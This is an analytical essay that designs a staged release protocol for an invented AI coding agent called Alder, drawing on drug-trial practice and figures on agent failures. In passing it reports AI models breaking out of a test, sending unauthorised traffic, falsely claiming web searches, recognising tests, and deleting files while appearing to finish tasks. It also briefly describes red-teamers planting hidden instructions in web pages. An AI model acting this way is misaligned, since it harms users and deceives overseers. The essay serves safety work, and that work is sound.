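A rough calculation can show when a wait is worthwhile. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a grave flaw, and a 14-day stage has a 50% chance of revealing it. The wait then has a 1% chance of preventing the harm, so it is worthwhile only if the harm would outweigh 1,400 days of the model's benefits, or nearly four years' worth. If 40% of the harm would happen anyway, because users switch to a rival with the same flaw, the threshold rises to about 2,300 days. Few ordinary bugs would do that much harm, but helping someone make a biological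 weapon or cripple a power grid could. A staged release also gives up fewer benefits than a full delay, since the early users get them straight away.

The problem of competition is more specific to AI. A drug company usually has a patent, so others can't sell the same molecule while it runs its trials, and competitors with different drugs face the same regulator. AI developers have neither protection. Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match the scores of earlier closed ones in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. If the leading closed developer held back a new model for 90 days, an open rival might match it within days of its release. A 14-day wait would use up about 15% of the 93-day lead.

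Delaying a release might slow a company's rivals too, because some of them train on the leading model's answers, but the company cannot count on that. A company acting alone can accept the delay from short stages, but waits of several months probably need a rule that also applies to its competitors.

Such a rule would not necessarily drive development to the most lenient country. Carpenter and Ezell point out that Europe long had weaker drug rules than the US but moved towards the stricter American standard. They think common rules matter even more for AI, because its harms can spread easily across borders. But drug regulators had decades to converge.

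### Where software has the advantage

AI developers can also test two models on exactly the same task from exactly the same starting point. Drug researchers can't do this with two drugs in one patient, because they can't return the illness to its original state after giving the first drug.

This makes comparisons much more precise. Suppose an old model fails 500 of 10,000 tasks and a new one fails 550 of a different 10,000. The difference could easily be chance, since it is only about 1.6 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. Suppose instead that both models attempt the same 10,000 tasks and both fail 450 of them. The old model alone then fails 50 tasks, and the new one alone fails 100. The standard error falls to about √150, or 12, and the difference of 50 is about four times that. The developer has good evidence that the new model is worse without exposing anyone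 to it. Repeating the tests takes few resources, though a model may recognise them as tests.

Developers can also usually withdraw an AI model faster than a drug leaves the body. A drug with a 72-hour half-life takes ten days to fall to a tenth of its level in the body, but a developer can cut off access to a hosted model in minutes.

Complete logs may be the greatest advantage. Patients forget symptoms or never report them, while a developer can record every command an agent runs. When somebody discovers a new kind of failure, staff can search months of old records for earlier cases, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's models broke out of a test. The records may contain private information, which limits how long a developer should keep them and who may read them. They are also useful only once somebody understands them. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the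 agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

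## A staged release protocol worked through for one model

Alder is an invented frontier model that writes software and can work alone as an agent. Its developer, also invented, has several thousand employees and 10 million customers, who currently use an older model. The protocol for releasing Alder is an illustration, and another developer could reasonably choose different thresholds.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, gives a sense of the scale. It had 20 million weekly users in August 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026). Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the median OpenAI employee had Codex agents running for 2.5 hours on June 11. That is equivalent to ten 15-minute sessions, so the calculations here assume ten sessions per person per day, although typical customers outside OpenAI run agents less.

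*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often coding agents cause damage. The researchers used an AI model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for cases where a developer objected to what an agent had done. The search found 16,118 cases, about 90% of which led only to wasted effort and lost trust. Eleven cases, about one per 1,900 sessions, were in the most severe class of damage. The count leaves out damage that nobody complained about, and the AI model matched experts' severity ratings only 64% of the time. The protocol assumes that the older model causes someone to lose files or data in 1 session in 2,000.

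### The stages

Each stage has a minimum wait, followed by a two-day review.

| Stage | Permissions | People exposed | Minimum wait (days of the schedule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests without users | Every tool, in a sandbox with no internet | None | 14 days (1–14) |
| Internal sentinels | Proposes changes to a separate copy of the code; a person approves each one | 1 employee for 2 days, then 10 | 7 days (17–23) |
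| Wider internal use | Makes reversible changes to shared code, up to 1 hour unsupervised | 1,000 employees | 14 days (26–39) |
| Vetted organisations | Makes reversible changes to their code, up to 8 hours unsupervised | 5,000 people at 50 organisations | 14 days (42–55) |
| Random customers | Makes reversible changes to their code, up to 1 hour unsupervised | 1,000 for 3 days, then 100,000 | 14 days (58–71) |
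| General access | The same at first; other tools open one at a time | 1 million for 7 days, then all 10 million | 7 days (74–80); everyone from day 83 |
| Open weights | Whatever the user chooses | Anyone, permanently | At least 180 days after general access |

A single grave event, such as Alder entering an outsider's computers without permission, halts the release at any stage before open weights. The protocol also counts the people who lose work and compares that total with the number who would have lost work with the older model.

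| Stage | Evidence needed to go on | Halt if this many people lose work | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests without users | No escapes, and no worse than the older model on the same million replayed sessions | Nobody exposed; halt on any outside connection | Heads of safety and security |
| Internal sentinels | At least 8 people finish 20 sessions each; staff check every changed file | 2 (0.3 expected) | Heads of safety and security |
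| Wider internal use | At least 800 people use it on five or more days; paid attackers have no unfixed finding | 88 (68 expected) | Both heads and an independent panel |
| Vetted organisations | At least 40 organisations report in full; no unfixed finding | 407 (339 expected) | Chief executive and panel |
| Random customers | Staff have explained every serious complaint; no unfixed finding | 6,460 (5,380 expected) | Chief executive and panel |
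| General access, first million | The same, and staff can still review complaints within a day | 41,400 (34,500 expected) | Chief executive and panel |
| Open weights | Attackers who remove the safeguards and retrain the model gain no serious new ability to do harm | No halt is possible | Board and panel |

In the two internal stages, these limits keep the chance of a false alarm to about 3% and 1%. The later stages are so large that even a trivial difference from the older model would be statistically significant. They therefore halt only if a fifth more people lose work than expected.

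The minimum numbers of active users follow a rule from drug trials. The European Medicines Agency wants a trial's plan to state how many participants must have completed their scheduled visits before a review. It also wants reviewers to consider participants who dropped out. Alder's developer should likewise interview employees who stop using the model, because they may have stopped after a failure.

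The protocol also has to limit how many agents each person runs. Johnston and colleagues found that 28.6% of OpenAI's Codex users ran five or more agents at once at some point in a week, and that the heaviest 1% logged about 71 hours of agent time a day. A one-hour limit on each agent does little to restrain someone running dozens. Alder's users get one agent at a time in the sentinel stage and up to three at once later. The developer also has to enforce the cap of 1,000 employees, since staff may adopt a useful agent quickly. *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that that share had risen from roughly 40%.

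Staff test the off switch before each stage. OpenAI can halt a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). With 10 million customers each running ten sessions a day, about 40,000 new Alder sessions would start in that time, so the developer also needs automatic limits on what Alder can do. For gradual rollouts, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends restoring the old version automatically in response to triggers such as an alert about leaked data or an abnormal pattern of tool use.

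The independent panel is the biggest departure from current practice. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI has since begun bringing outside assessors into the company, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Organisations like these could provide members for Alder's panel, which would also need the power to refuse the next stage.

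### Replaying old sessions

The million replayed sessions in the first stage extend a method in which a new model rewrites the last reply in a real conversation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* to predict how often OpenAI's models would misbehave, and compared the predictions with what happened after release. When the rate of a fault changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

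For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses, drawing on about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI employees. At first, a model asked to tell the real session from the simulated one chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. That figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, old tool responses and read-only access to network services.

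One prediction by Williams and colleagues was too low by a factor of about 21. They expected GPT-5.4 to use its browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. The error arose mainly because the simulation did not match the live system closely enough. The tenfold safety factor used for drugs would not have covered it. Good replay results therefore let Alder enter the sentinel stage, but with the same low permissions as before.

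### A paid team of attackers

Vetted users are unlikely to attempt misuse, so the developer hires 200 people to attack Alder. They work 40 hours a week for six weeks, spanning the stages of wider internal use, release to vetted organisations and release to randomly chosen customers. At $150 an hour, their 48,000 hours cost $7.2 million.

Some of the attackers testing Alder try to get dangerous help from it directly. Others hide instructions in code or web pages that an honest user's agent will read, because an attacker doesn't need an Alder account to misuse someone else's agent. All of them work on isolated computers, with the same permissions and safeguards that customers will get. The developer excludes their sessions from its counts of ordinary failures. If the attackers find a serious problem, the next stage can't begin until engineers have fixed it and the attackers have tried to break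 the fix.

If a jailbreak takes 20,000 hours to find on average, this team has a 91% chance of finding it, which is much better than a short test would give. But if one customer in 1,000 spends an hour a week on attacks once access is general, then within five weeks the public will have spent more time attacking the model than the team did. The developer should therefore keep some attackers on the payroll and offer rewards to outsiders.

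### What a clean stage can rule out

By the rule of three, it takes about 3 million sessions without a case to rule out a harm that occurs in more than one session in a million. A thousand people running ten sessions a day would need 300 days to reach that total, while 100,000 people would need three days.

Those figures assume that every session is independent. The table also shows the result if sessions by the same person have a correlation of 0.1.

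| Stage, if no harm occurs | Sessions | Rules out rates above (independent) | Rules out rates above (correlation 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal sentinels | 520 | 1 in 170 | 1 in 28 |
| Wider internal use | 140,000 | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 3,100 |
| Vetted organisations | 700,000 | 1 in 230,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Random customers | 11 million | 1 in 3.7 million | 1 in 310,000 |
| General access, first million | 70 million | 1 in 23 million | 1 in 3 million |

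With that correlation, 100,000 people can never provide more information than 1 million independent sessions, so they could not rule out a one-in-a-million harm even if the developer waited for years. A million people could do so in a day, but the developer would already have exposed all of them. If customers run two sessions a day instead of ten, the limit for the random stage changes little, from 1 in 310,000 to 1 in 240,000.

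Small cohorts therefore help find common failures, such as lost files, and the random stage can find much rarer ones. If a harm would be rare but grave, the developer needs other evidence about it before exposing as many people as the random stage does.

Engineers can sometimes get that evidence by staging a rare situation and observing how the model behaves in it. Suppose Alder finds a stranger's password in one session in a million, and uses it without permission in 1% of those cases. The harm occurs once in 100 million sessions, so engineers would need about 300 million sessions of ordinary use for a 95% chance of seeing it. Staging the situation 300 times in a sandbox would give them the same chance. This works only if someone thinks of the situation and Alder does not recognise the test. For harms that nobody has thought of, the best protection is to limit what Alder can do, for instance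 by blocking connections to unfamiliar computers.

### Scenario 1: Alder deletes files in the first week

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested coding agents for damage that can go unnoticed when a task is finished. In up to 67.5% of file management cases, agents misread or did not read files they needed to understand before acting. They often still appeared to complete the task.

Suppose that in 2% of sessions Alder deletes a file that looks unused but contains someone's notes. The sandbox tests missed this because engineers had built the test projects without any stray notes.

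The first employee runs 20 sessions in two days and has a 33% chance of losing a file during that time. Nine colleagues then join. The chance that at least two people have lost files is 66% by the end of day three and 92% by the end of day four. The stage halts when a second person loses a file. Staff are able to restore the files because everyone is working on a separate copy of the code, and engineers start looking for the cause.

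This depends on how staff check the work. An employee may miss one deletion when approving a long list of changes, and will then see that the task succeeded. Reviewers therefore compare all the files before and after each session. They also count deletions the employee refused, because later users will let the model act without approving each step.

If the developer had released Alder to all 10 million customers on the first day, the same fault would have deleted about 2 million files that day.

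### Scenario 2: a fault that takes 90 days to appear

In one session in 10,000, Alder sets up a website's security certificate without arranging its renewal. Browsers use the certificate to check that they have reached the right site. It works for 90 days and then expires, and browsers start warning visitors not to continue.

During wider internal use, employees run 10,000 sessions a day, so on average Alder makes this mistake once a day from day 26. Nothing fails until about day 116. By then Alder has passed every stage, and customers admitted on day 83 have acquired about 330,000 faulty certificates.

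The early users still provide a warning that releasing Alder to everyone at once would not have given. Their websites start to fail about 57 days before those of the customers who joined on day 83. In that time, staff can search the logs for every certificate Alder created and tell customers which ones to renew. This works only if the developer keeps monitoring early users after their stage ends, and somebody connects a broken website with a task from three months earlier.

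A very rare harm may not occur at all in the early stages. If Alder breaks into another company's computers once in 100 million independent sessions, there is an 11% chance of seeing it by the end of the random stage, and a 56% chance by the time the first million customers have used Alder for a week. With 10 million customers, it would happen about once a day. Continuous monitoring and an immediate halt would limit the damage, but restricting Alder's access to outside computers could prevent the first case.

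### Updating Alder midway

Engineers will want to change Alder before day 83, at least to fix problems the stages reveal. The European Medicines Agency expects the material used in a drug's main animal studies to represent what people will receive in the trial. Likewise, evidence from an earlier version of Alder has to apply to the new one.

For Alder, an update means any change to the model, its standing instructions, its tools, its safeguards or the software that connects them. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* found that the same models behaved very differently in different agent systems, which is why the definition includes that software. Williams and colleagues also found that the frequency of a typical fault varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to standing instructions may explain part of this.

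Commercial products can change within days of release. 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that soon after GPT-5.6's general launch, OpenAI reduced the amount of text the model could consider at once from 372,000 to 272,000 tokens (pieces of words) and reversed an experimental setting for how intensively the model reasoned.

Alder's engineers can immediately make a change that only removes permissions or blocks more requests. For any other update, they run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 tasks and count how often only one version takes a consequential action, such as deleting a file. The same model can act differently on two attempts, so they also run the old version twice and subtract the difference between those runs.

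| Extra difference between versions | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.1% of tasks | Alder stays at its current stage, and 1% of that stage's users try the new version first for two days |
| 0.1% to 1% | Alder goes back one stage |
| More than 1%, or any new tool | Alder goes back to internal sentinels |

Suppose engineers retrain Alder at the end of day 65, during the random stage, and find a difference of 0.4%. The new version goes to the vetted organisations for 14 days and then starts the random stage again. This delays general access by 24 days, to day 107. Meanwhile, the 100,000 customers return to the older model, or keep the earlier version of Alder if the fault is minor.

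A difference of zero would rule out differences in more than 0.03% of similar tasks. That still allows up to 30,000 altered sessions a day at general access, so it would not prove that the update was harmless. This is why even a small update goes to a few people first.

Under this rule, an engineer who keeps making medium-sized improvements could prevent Alder from ever reaching the public, so the developer should group changes and save most of them for the next model.

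### Would a company accept the delay?

The whole schedule takes 82 days, including 12 days of reviews. Alder takes 41 days to go from its first outside users to general access, about three times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's 13-day preview. The four launches that Williams and colleagues studied came about two months apart, so Alder's successor could be ready for testing before Alder reaches everyone.

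Staging delays each model's public release, but new models can still arrive every two months. Employees can try the successor while customers try Alder, much as a drug company runs trials of several drugs at once. The developer would need enough staff to monitor both models.

Commercial pressure is strongest when customers first get a better model. 董 reports that the combined weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, passed 8 million within days of GPT-5.6's launch. Hours after OpenAI announced 7 million users, Anthropic extended a price promotion and raised its coding agent's weekly usage limits by half. A company that admitted only 100,000 customers for two weeks could lose many others to a competitor. But it would also avoid some of the strain on servers that OpenAI faced when its traffic reached about twice its previous peak within 48 hours.

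Companies have accepted delays after serious incidents. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and said the decision put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to act collectively and for governments to change the incentives. Amodei wants the law to require a wait before a new model helps build the next one. That wait is about as long as Alder's whole schedule.

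A developer acting alone would probably accept the internal stages and the release to vetted organisations, which resemble what leading companies already do. It would be more likely to resist the random stage and the panel's veto. The developer could halve every minimum wait and finish in 47 days. A seven-day random stage would rule out almost the same rare harms as a 14-day one, because it would still include 100,000 people.

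The main drawback of halving the schedule is that slow harms would have less time to appear. If half of the remaining hidden harms appear every 30 days, 61% of those affecting the first outside users would appear before general access under the full schedule, compared with 42% under the halved one. The halved schedule may be acceptable for a minor improvement to Alder, but a model that can do much more without supervision needs the full one.
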